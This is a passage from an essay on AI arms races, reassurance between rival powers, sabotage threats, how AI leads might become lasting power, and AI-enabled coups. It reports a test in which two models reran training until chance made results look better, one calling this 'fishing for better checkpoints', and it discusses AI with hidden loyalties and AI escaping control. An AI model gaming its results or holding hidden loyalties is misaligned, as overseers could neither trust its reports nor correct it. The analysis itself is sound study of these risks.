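With five teams, each has only a one in five chance of being the winner that causes the disaster. The added risk from a safety cut of 0.01 therefore lowers a team's expected payoff by just 0.002, and the teams keep cutting until safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster reaches 80%. Lower enmity makes teams more careful. If two teams have an enmity of 0.5, even the first cut gains each only 0.005, no more than it loses from the added risk, so they keep full precautions. For *n* teams with enmity *e*, the equilibrium safety level is µ/(*en*), up to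 a maximum of 1.

The model also covers teams that know their own capability, or everybody's. With µ equal to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

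Knowledge raises the risk because teams can see when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak can compensate by taking fewer precautions. If everyone's capability is public, the leader has to cut its safety far enough that the second-place team won't try to undercut it. The leader's safety level then equals its lead divided by the enmity, so a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2 if enmity is 1, and 0.4 if enmity is 0.5.

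There are exceptions. When enmity is lower, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own, as the table shows. More teams can also reduce the risk when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%. The risk falls because only weak teams gamble in this case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

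Nobody knows the real values of µ or enmity, so the percentages aren't forecasts. The model also assumes that cutting precautions helps a team win, so it can't be evidence that this is true of AI. It is useful for showing how cautious people can come to accept a terrible risk one small step at a time.

It also gives some support to people who want a lead, since a leader that is further ahead can take more precautions. But pursuing a lead may make rivals more hostile. If a country raised its lead from 0.2 to 0.3 with measures that raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.9, its safety level would fall from 0.4 to 0.33.

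### Reassuring a rival

Armstrong and colleagues think people can reduce enmity, for instance by building trust or agreeing on common aims. That is difficult if one country may soon be able to destroy the others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could show its rivals that it wouldn't "trample" them, meaning use powerful AI to threaten their survival.

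Their main fear is preventive war. They doubt that AI will necessarily give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, but a rival government that feared America would gain one might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war, or develop its own AI more recklessly. Keeping the work in private hands might not reassure that government. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program became better than any human at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

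Patell and Guest see two problems with trying to reassure a rival by making a public promise that America would damage its reputation by breaking. First, a country that keeps its word today might not keep it once AI has made it far more powerful, because it would gain so much more from breaking it. Second, a new president may have different intentions, and the current president's intentions may change once world domination starts to look possible. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if America gained from it.

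A stronger approach is to make trampling difficult or impossible even for a government that wants to. The paper calls such steps "foreclosure guarantees". Its wider list of measures includes writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for how models should behave, and using hardware to prevent AI systems from having certain abilities. Some of the more effective options depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

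Patell and Guest concede that these measures probably won't be enough if a rival is certain both that America will get a decisive advantage and that America wants to use it. But a real government would be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether America is on course to get it, and whether America would use it to dominate others. As a hypothetical example, if the government gave each of these a 50% chance, assuming the previous ones were true, it would put the danger at 12.5%. American restraint that lowered only the last figure to 20% would cut the danger to 5%, which might make waiting look better than war.

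The paper defends this concession, which some Americans would call needless, on the grounds that a war with a major power would be a disaster for America too. It adds that the United States sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning. Restraint would fit badly with Amodei's coalition if its members also used their intelligence agencies to weaken autocracies from the inside. Restraint also addresses only half of the case against racing. A reassured rival may slow down, but America would still be building a system it might not be able to control.

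### If the rival keeps going

Defenders of racing reply that one side's restraint is useless if the other side carries on. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. If both countries have a capability of 10 and the multiple is 1, each has a security of 0. If one pauses while the other goes on to 12, the security of the one that paused drops to −2. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country races whatever the other does, although both would be safer if neither did.

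But the formula includes only capability, not the risk of disaster, so under it pausing can never make a country more secure. The paper's reason is that a rival getting ahead is an immediate danger, while misaligned AI is a future one. That may fairly describe how governments think, but it doesn't justify their thinking.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models governments that weigh the advantage of winning against the harm from uncontrolled AI. They can either pause completely or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. The paper argues that if the catastrophe is bad enough to outweigh the benefit of a risky win, self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

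Even so, a country that stopped alone would still be exposed to its rival's accident, and to its rival's victory if there was no accident. It might reasonably stop only if it expected the other to stop as well. This is a much more hopeful situation than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would cheat even if it knew the other was keeping its word. Here both sides would want to keep an agreement once they trusted it, unless one of them could gain a safe victory by cheating. (Some writers would enforce restraint with threats of sabotage instead.)

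Each side can trust an agreement only if it can check that the other is keeping it, which is why Aschenbrenner distrusted an early treaty. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that see what a rival has built only after a delay, because companies develop AI systems internally before deploying them. A firm that broke the agreement could use that delay to get well ahead.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by the economists Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance and share the risk of a disaster. They may race indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge made races more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose once and can't respond to one another, so a team that learns a rival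 is close can only gamble more. Firms that watch each other over time can slow down on condition that the others do the same, which requires knowing what the others are doing.

Inspectors could start by counting chips and data centres, which are harder to hide than software and come from only a few suppliers. But they still wouldn't know what people were running on the chips, and better algorithms could keep raising capabilities on the same hardware.

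Governments have begun to seek agreements on AI, though so far on easier matters than its speed. A few days before President Trump met Xi Jinping in September, *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (Campbell, 2026) argued that a sweeping deal to slow AI was unlikely but that the two might cooperate on its worst dangers. They agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Also in September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, so a company that thought a competitor was breaking it could stop complying.

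Britain wants something broader. It takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027 and hopes to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact", which Burnham announced on 30 November. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
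- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these limits how fast anyone can go, so countries could sign the Compact and carry on racing. The third is the most useful for a later agreement on speed, because enforcing that agreement would require governments to have inspectors with access to the laboratories. The G20 is also a better place to start than a club of allies, because both the United States and China belong to it.

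The leaders' summit isn't until November 2027, and Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait that long to act. Britain also plans to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). So it will be asking other countries to accept safeguards that it hasn't yet made binding at home.

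### When racing is worth the risk

The best reply to Tegmark is that racing is dangerous, but losing to a dictatorship could be just as bad. A reader of *The Hopium Wars* thought this was the real disagreement. The reader put Amodei's estimate of an AI catastrophe at 5–25%, but guessed that Amodei saw a 50–75% chance of permanent authoritarianism if nobody acted to prevent it. Someone with those beliefs could fully understand the danger of losing control and still want to race.

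A simple calculation shows what such a person has to believe. Suppose that racing would lower the chance of a rival dominating the world by 10 percentage points, and that this domination would be half as bad as losing control of AI. Racing would then do more good than harm only if it raised the risk of losing control by less than 5 points (10 × 0.5). These numbers are invented, but anyone who favours racing is relying on estimates of this kind.

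The limit depends heavily on how bad the rival's rule would be. If it would be as bad as losing control, racing could add up to 10 points of risk and still be worthwhile. If it would be a tenth as bad, perhaps because the tyranny would eventually collapse, the limit is 1 point.

Only the risk that racing adds counts against it. Someone who thinks AI has a 25% chance of escaping control whoever builds it can still favour racing, if racing doesn't raise that figure much. But if the total risk is only 8% and racing accounts for 6 of those percentage points, they should oppose it. Torres's comparison with the fertiliser company leaves out the risk that would exist without racing, because no rival was about to make the same compound.

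The harder AI is to control, the less there is to gain by beating a rival to it, because a rival can't use AI to dominate the world if that AI has escaped. Assuming that a rival would both lose control of its AI and dominate the world with it counts the same case twice. Suppose that racing makes the rival 20 percentage points less likely to develop advanced AI first, and that the rival would dominate the world if it controlled its AI. If it had a 50% chance of control, racing would reduce the chance of domination by 10 points. If it had a 10% chance, the reduction would be only 2 points, and the limit on added risk would fall from 5 points to 1.

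Racing could also provoke a preventive war. Countries have options besides racing or giving up. Tegmark replied to the reader that even people who mainly fear tyranny needn't build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it. Both sides could keep improving AI that they can control, and nuclear weapons would still deter them from trying to conquer each other. Amodei has argued that powerful AI might defeat that deterrent, so this option depends on controllable AI not becoming powerful enough to do so.

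Officials are unlikely to work this out calmly during a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. If a rival's rule would be half as bad as losing control, an extra 10 percentage points of risk would be justified only if racing made domination by the rival at least 20 points less likely. That is plausible only if a rival that got advanced AI first could turn its lead into lasting power over everyone else.

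## Would a lead in AI become lasting power?

The favoured group needs a lasting lead as much as its rival would. If a careful coalition fell behind after a year, it could no longer hold anyone else back.

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), where it means enough of a lead to "achieve complete world domination". Bostrom argued that whether anyone gets one depends largely on how long the jump from human-level AI to superintelligence takes compared with the gap between the leading projects. If the jump takes a week and the projects are six months apart, the first will finish before the second starts. If it takes 20 years, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

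A country that is able to dominate others may not do so. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, yet it didn't stop the Soviet Union from taking over eastern Europe or building its own bomb. The United States had few bombs at first and little desire for another war. A lead in AI could also fade if the leader can't turn it into weapons or wealth in time, or doesn't want to.

### How a few months could become a large gap

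Cotra (2026) points out in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. At the present pace that gap is small, and customers can switch between Claude and ChatGPT without losing much. But if AI takes over AI research and progress becomes much faster, the leader will improve far more in those few months than it does now.

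If capability doubles every *d* months, a lead of *g* months makes the leader 2^(*g*/*d*) times as capable as the follower. Cotra doesn't give any doubling times, but *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for RAND, cites estimates that better software has recently had about the same effect as doubling a developer's compute every six months. It also cites estimates that automating AI research might shorten the doubling time to one or two months.

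| Capability doubles every | Advantage from a 3-month lead | Advantage from a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| 2 months | 2.8 times | 64 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 4,096 times |

Doubling the compute behind a model makes it somewhat better, not twice as good at everything, and nobody knows how much an eightfold advantage would help in a war. The multiples in the table also assume that progress stays fast. The follower goes through the same acceleration three months later, so if progress then slows to a doubling every year for both, the leader's advantage shrinks from 8 times back to 1.2 times. A leader would therefore have only a limited time to make its advantage permanent.

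Cotra thinks that might be long enough. The leading company's AI could become so much better than everyone else's that the police and the armed forces would have to rely on it for protection, even against the company itself. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

How likely this is depends partly on how quickly the company could build what its AI designed. If that took years of building robots and factories, the work would be hard to hide, and other countries would have more time to respond.

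### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson considers whether the leader in AI could become so rich that everyone else no longer mattered.

Rich countries' economies have grown at fairly steady rates, so an economy eight times as large as another tends to stay about eight times as large. Davidson thinks AGI could change this by making growth speed up as an economy gets larger. Today a country can build more machines, but it can't manufacture more workers to run them. With AI and robots it could, and the new workers' output would pay for more of them.

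His equation for this is Y(*t*) = Y₀/(1 − *k*Y₀*t*), where Y₀ is a country's output at the start and *k* sets how strongly size speeds up growth. Suppose country A produces 60% of the world's output and initially grows at 6% a year, while country B produces 40% and initially grows at 4%. After 10 years A produces 69% of the total, after 15 years 86%, and after 16 years 93%. The equation makes A's output infinite during the 17th year, so it can describe a real economy only until physical limits slow growth.

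This example assumes that the two countries don't trade. Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy, so the United States, with about a quarter of world output, couldn't outgrow the rest of the world if the other countries traded with one another. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc must start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. America and its allies already have that. The United States might get there alone. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take America's share to about 70%. (Since a share can't exceed 100%, the eightfold rise here is in America's output relative to everyone else's.)

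No country makes everything it needs, and America would struggle to make advanced chips without Dutch machines. But if output were doubling every year, the leading country might accept a large temporary loss to pull away from its rivals, or threaten to cut them off to negotiate better terms.

Davidson is more worried about copying. Even if American AI did the world's cognitive work, most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials would still be abroad. An American AI company could make a lot of money by telling German workers how to build robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more there. If several AI companies competed for the business, the German firms might keep most of the profit. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop its companies from making some of the most profitable sales in history.

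Davidson tentatively thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks this would most likely happen if America and its allies extended their export controls on chips. The allies would have to trust one another, because if 51 of 100 equal countries outgrew the other 49, 26 of the 51 could then outgrow the remaining 25. The leader might also make a temporary advantage permanent by claiming the energy and materials of the solar system, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

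A single company would find it harder. In Davidson's example, a company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before a competitor matches its AI. To overtake the roughly $400 trillion owned by the rest of the world, it would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. If its capital doubled once a year, Davidson's estimate for the period after AGI, it would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months.

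Davidson deliberately leaves out military intervention, which is a large omission because countries that could see themselves becoming irrelevant would have strong reason to intervene while they still could. Most economists also don't expect AGI to speed up growth that much. In one set of RAND simulations, embracing AI agents adds 3.8 percentage points to an economy's growth rate. If only one of two equal countries got that boost and kept it for 20 years, it would end up about twice as rich as the other, which is a big lead but not world domination.

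### When leads last and when they fade

Sytsma's model shows how a lead could last even without an intelligence explosion. It tracks the gaps between two competing blocs in AI quality, AI use, and hardware. Copying tends to close each gap, but the gaps reinforce one another. Better AI gets used more, so its developers learn more about how to improve it and earn more to spend on hardware.

When hardware isn't scarce, a lead grows if these feedbacks are stronger than the copying. This happens when the effect of use on quality, multiplied by the effect of quality on use, is greater than the product of the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would close by themselves. If both gaps would close by about a fifth each year, that product is 0.04. The lead would keep growing if each feedback had a strength of 0.3 (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), but would fade if each had a strength of 0.1 (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01).

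Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different input values. In about a fifth of the runs, the follower was on course to catch up. In half of all runs, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. In the rest, the gap between the blocs grew slowly, and after 20 years the leader was only about 30% richer on average.

This result depends heavily on the model's assumptions, so it is not a 50% chance of extreme dominance in the real world. One number in the model determines whether AI progress feeds on itself, which it does at any value above zero. Sytsma drew that number evenly from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs had something like an intelligence explosion built in. Those runs produced 96% of the 100-fold gaps. Only 82 of the roughly 1,500 other runs, or about 5%, ended in a gap that large. The model also assumes that AGI can replace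 human workers perfectly and that nobody loses control of it.

Lengthening the leader's head start from three months to two years made almost no difference to how often the follower caught up, but it made the extreme outcomes more common. In economies where investment adjusts quickly, they rose from 46% to 62% of runs. In this model, whether a lead lasts depends on feedback, while the length of the head start mostly affects how large the lead grows, a distinction seldom made by people who want to sprint for a few extra months.

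Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. Moderate efforts to restrict the leader's technology and hardware prevented a 100-fold gap in about two-thirds of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6% of the cases with one. The cases with an explosion still took about ten years on average to reach that gap, much longer than in Cotra's scenario.

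### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people were still involved.

AI now writes more than 75% of the lab's production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). But about 88% of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people, and writing code is only part of research. If coding took up 30% of a project's time and AI made it instantaneous, the project would still take 70% as long, so the team would work about 1.4 times as fast. That is useful but far too little to produce the lower rows of the table.

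In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. His statement and the safety report's statement can both be true, since The News International uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, and AI can do that without making the whole process much faster. Kavukcuoglu was also speaking several weeks after the report came out. Neither statement is ideal evidence, because Google has reasons to sound reassuring in a safety report and impressive in an interview. Higher spending could also explain much of the faster pace of releases, as Google's parent company, Alphabet, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year.

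*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more independent test, run by Epoch AI. Researchers asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better way of training AI, giving each 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

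Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after the researchers accounted for how much it slowed training. It also seemed to be based on older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method didn't work at all. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until random variation made their results look better, and Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Two newer models failed to match the human method, even though they had probably seen the paper describing it during training.

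The test was harder than it sounds because the models had to match a published success, and most human researchers who spent 3,000 chip-hours looking for a new technique would probably fail to do that too. The models also worked alone, whereas developers use AI alongside people. But an intelligence explosion requires AI that can do most of the research without much help, and these models couldn't report their results honestly. If people have to check everything, that will limit how fast the research goes.

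Owen and Bye nevertheless call recent progress exceptionally fast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reached a similar view in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), written for METR, which tests frontier models. They added that these capabilities were getting harder to measure. The public evidence is consistent with AI giving researchers a moderate boost. It doesn't show capability doubling every month or two, but outsiders would probably be among the last to know if that began.

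### How fast followers catch up

Leads among the top companies have been short. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro each went straight to first place on a leading index of model performance. By about August 2026, Google's best models were roughly 15 points behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to FutureSearch. That month the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab. By the end of November, DeepTech had published *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* ("Why is Gemini suddenly good again?", 2026). Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, which didn't keep it in the lead but may have helped it recover.

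Chinese developers are further behind. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that their best models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap ranging from four to 14 months. This fits Anthropic's estimate in May of at least several months. The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight, so the models anyone can download trail the frontier by a similar amount.

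It is hard to say how much of that lag is due to export controls, which the United States introduced in October 2022. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Chinese companies also own only a small share of the world's AI compute, but they might own less than their American competitors even without the controls, because they spend less. In early 2025 Alibaba pledged about $53 billion for AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, roughly a quarter of what Alphabet plans to spend in 2026 alone.

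A rough calculation suggests that the controls have held back China's hardware more than its models. By Segal's figures, the United States had five times as much AI computing power as China in May 2025. The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing four- or fivefold a year, so a fivefold gap should put China about a year behind, but its models lag by closer to seven months on average. Efficient engineering, chips rented abroad and copying could all help explain the difference. Supporters of the controls can reply that China might have caught up completely without them, though nobody can test this.

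The chip shortage could hurt China more once AI does most of the research, because a country with a fifth of the chips could run only about a fifth as many AI researchers of the same quality.

The dispute over copying is mostly about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers to many questions. This lets a developer avoid much of the trial and error that went into the stronger model. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

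Distillation works, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own large models. People disagree about whether companies should be allowed to distil a competitor's models, and about how much of China's progress depends on it. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much worse the Chinese models would have been without them. According to Forethought, DeepSeek copied American training techniques for its R1 model and improved on them, so some of the work was its own. Blocking distillation would lengthen the American lead considerably if it accounts for most of China's catching up, but would make little difference if it accounts for only a small part.

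Blocking it would be difficult in any case. A company has to let customers see its model's answers, and even an announcement can reveal a lot. OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by publishing a graph showing that it did better with more compute per question. A developer could stop distillation by keeping its best model for internal use, as in one of Cotra's scenarios, but it would give up the sales that pay for its chips.

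Past lags may be a poor guide to an intelligence explosion. In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a reader argued that people leak, spy and copy at an ordinary human pace, while the leader's AI would keep getting faster. The same seven-month lag would leave a follower 2.2 times behind if capability doubled every six months, but 128 times behind if it doubled every month. The follower would have AI to help it copy, but that AI would be worse than the leader's.

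### Whether rivals would sabotage the leader

A country that couldn't catch up might try to stop the leader instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's project to build AI that could dominate it. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

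A government might start by spying on its rival's laboratories, then hack them to ruin a training run, and finally bomb the data centres or their power stations. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think these threats already deter bids for dominance to some extent, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. They want governments to make the threats more predictable by telling one another what would provoke an attack, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. If they are right, premise 5 of the favoured-group argument is doubtful even if AI progress becomes very fast, because rivals wouldn't let anyone keep the lead.

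The first difficulty is detection. A missile launch is visible from space, but an algorithm that makes research ten times faster might exist only on a company's servers. Even Google's own statements leave it unclear how much AI is speeding up its research. Governments have missed much larger projects. The Soviet Union employed about 40,000 people in a secret biological weapons programme, and Western governments didn't grasp its size until defectors told them.

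False alarms would be dangerous too. Suppose that 5% of advanced AI projects are close to giving their owners dominance, and that a rival's spies judge each project correctly 90% of the time. Out of 100 projects, they would on average correctly flag 4.5 of the five dangerous ones, but also wrongly flag 9.5 of the 95 harmless ones. If the rival attacked every project its spies flagged, about two-thirds of the attacks would hit harmless projects. Better spying would help, but as AI progress sped up, governments would have less time to check before they acted.

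Attacking a rival's AI projects could also lead to escalation. A quiet cyberattack might not start a war, but it might not achieve much either, since a company can restore its model from a backup and start again. Missiles would do more damage, but they would hit the territory of a nuclear power. A government would have to consider its rival's AI worse than the risk of nuclear war, and the rival would have to believe that it did. The more a country feared such attacks, the more reason it would have to hide its data centres or put them underground, which would make detection even harder.

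Defenders of MAIM can point to Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war. But sabotage can have limited effects, and Iran replaced the machines and carried on. A delay of a few months could still help a country that was only a few months behind, but that country would have to keep finding new ways to cause delays.

Sabotage is an even worse response to the kind of lead Davidson describes. A country that outgrew its rivals through trade and investment might never do anything they had named as a reason to attack, so they would have to decide whether to bomb its data centres because its economy was growing too fast.

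## Could the group in control turn AI on its own people?

A government that used its lead in AI only against its own citizens might never give foreign rivals a reason to sabotage it. Its own soldiers, officials, judges and voters, and the engineers who run its AI, would be best placed to stop it. Premise 4 of the favoured-group argument, that the favoured group would use AI better than its rival, depends heavily on these people, since democratic governments behave better than dictatorships partly because so many people can refuse to go along with them.

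### Why rulers need other people

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Enough members got into the building to hold a vote, and they voted 190 to 0 for him to lift it. He did so about six hours after the declaration. The commander of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the members out, and that he hadn't carried out the order. Yoon was the elected president of a rich democracy, and he failed partly because he depended on soldiers who had doubts.

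Dictators need people too. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 staff, and even more informers, to watch 16 million people.

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), explains how rulers' need for support shapes governments. The selectorate is everyone with some say in who rules. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs. In a democracy that means roughly enough voters to win an election, while in a military dictatorship it might mean a few hundred officers. Rulers stay in power by keeping the coalition at least as well off as a challenger would.

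A simplified example shows why the size of the coalition matters. Suppose a ruler has $10 billion a year to spend. Supporters considering changing sides can't be sure of a place in the challenger's coalition. If the challenger needs *W* supporters and can pick them from a selectorate of *S* people, the chance of a place is *W*/*S*, and each place is worth at most $10 billion/*W*. Multiplying the two shows that changing sides is worth at most $10 billion/*S*. The ruler has to offer each supporter slightly more than that.

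| | Supporters needed | Selectorate | Cost per supporter | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 10 million | 20 million | $500 | $5 billion |
| Dictatorship | 1,000 | 10,000 | $1 million | $1 billion |
| Dictatorship with AI soldiers and police | 10 | 10,000 | $1 million | $10 million |

The democratic ruler has to spend half the budget on supporters. Roads and hospitals are often a cheaper way to please 10 million people than sending them $500 each, and everyone else can use them too. The dictator can pay 1,000 people and keep the rest of the budget. If AI then takes over the work of 990 of them, the dictator has to please only ten people and can spend the other 99.9% on anything.

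The example treats supporters as interchangeable, but the last ten might not be. If only one of them could retrain the machines or switch them off, that person could demand far more than $1 million, or take over, so a ruler with an AI army would still have to fear whoever maintained it.

Although no machine can vote for them, voters' power also depends on soldiers and officials, because an election removes a president only if the people with weapons accept the result. Workers whom AI replaces could also no longer pressure a government by going on strike. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) points out that democracy is historically new and unusual, and argues that it arose from conditions that may not last. Almost six billion people now live in countries without free and fair elections, according to 80,000 Hours.

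The change would probably be slow. Thousands of people would have to build and install the machines before a ruler could rely on them instead of people, and any of those workers could object. Robots that can search a building or hold back a crowd are harder to make than software that reads messages. AI that nobody could fully control might also stop following the ruler's orders. These obstacles would give a country time to notice the change, but once the machines were in place, only the risk that they might disobey would still protect it.

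### Three risk factors for a coup

In April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought report on how a small group could use AI to seize power. It identifies three risk factors.

One risk is AI that is openly loyal to an institution's leader. Soldiers and civil servants in most democracies owe their loyalty to a constitution or to the law, and may refuse illegal orders. If AI replaces them and its developers train it to obey the head of government, nobody is left to refuse. A government could defend this as the ordinary chain of command. Armies have a legitimate reason to want weapons that reliably follow orders, and an official who automates one department after another may only be trying to save money. The danger would build up even if nobody was planning a coup, and a later leader who wanted one could use these systems to carry it out.

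Another risk is hidden loyalty, an AI's secret bias towards a small group, which Davidson and Hadshar also feared in a single Western project. It would be most useful to people who don't command an army. A company's chief executive can't give soldiers orders, but might gain influence over them if the armed forces ran on the company's AI. Hidden loyalties could also last a long time, because a model that had one could pass it on to successors it helped to train.

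The report's remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest capabilities, such as planning, persuasion, weapons research and finding flaws in other people's computers. A few people with a large enough advantage in these could outwit everyone who might stop them. The size of that advantage would depend mostly on whether AI was speeding up its own development.

A head of government could openly order AI that is loyal to them. A company leader would probably have to rely on AI that is secretly loyal to them, or on exclusive access to AI. If the two worked together, the politician could supply legal authority and armed forces while the company supplied AI that nobody else had. The politician's support would also remove the company's main obstacle, since governments normally restrain companies that become too powerful.

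A small group might also end up in charge without a coup. Hadshar described one such scenario in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025 and published by 80,000 Hours. AI makes people richer, and they vote for whoever offers them the most. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide the country's foreign policy and investments, and shape what everyone else reads and believes.

On the gradual route, elections would continue and soldiers would get no illegal orders that they could refuse. This makes it harder to stop than a coup, but it should also be easier to reverse while votes still count. It would meet Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme concentration only if people could no longer contest it.

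### How likely is it?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous essay from Forethought's newsletter, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve alignment, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of both conditions holding would count about 12 percentage points of risk from worlds where they hold, plus the risk of a takeover in worlds where either fails.

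Heads of government account for most of the 23%. The two most likely routes are an autocracy getting ahead of the democracies in AI and the elected leader of a democracy allying with a top AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

These figures are one person's judgements. Some are direct guesses, and others come from a simple model that combines more detailed guesses. The author says the ranges are wide. Small changes to such guesses can change the result a lot. If a takeover needs four steps and each has a 70% chance of succeeding, the takeover has a 24% chance. At 60% for each step, that falls to 13%, and at 80% it rises to 41%.

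The ranking of the routes is more useful than the total. A coalition that hurries to stay ahead of China makes the first big route less likely, because an autocracy has less chance of overtaking it. But hurrying may make the second more likely, because it brings the head of government and the leading company closer together and gives both reasons for secrecy. Supporters of a democratic lead usually consider only the first effect.

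The low figure for companies depends on a government noticing in time. Cotra is more worried about this. If the armed forces relied on AI that obeyed the company instead of their commanders, it would be as though "foreign double agents" ran the government. A reader, Linch, thought the government was more likely to partly or fully nationalise the companies, and that the executive branch would then decide what the AI was loyal to. That is closer to the ranking in *Paths to extreme power concentration*. It also seems the better guess on present evidence, because governments already intervene in AI companies and no company has yet had a long enough lead to escape them.

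A much larger group of experts has estimated something different, the severity of 24 risks from AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts from around the world took part in three rounds. They estimated severity only for the risks they had expertise in, by assigning probabilities to five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

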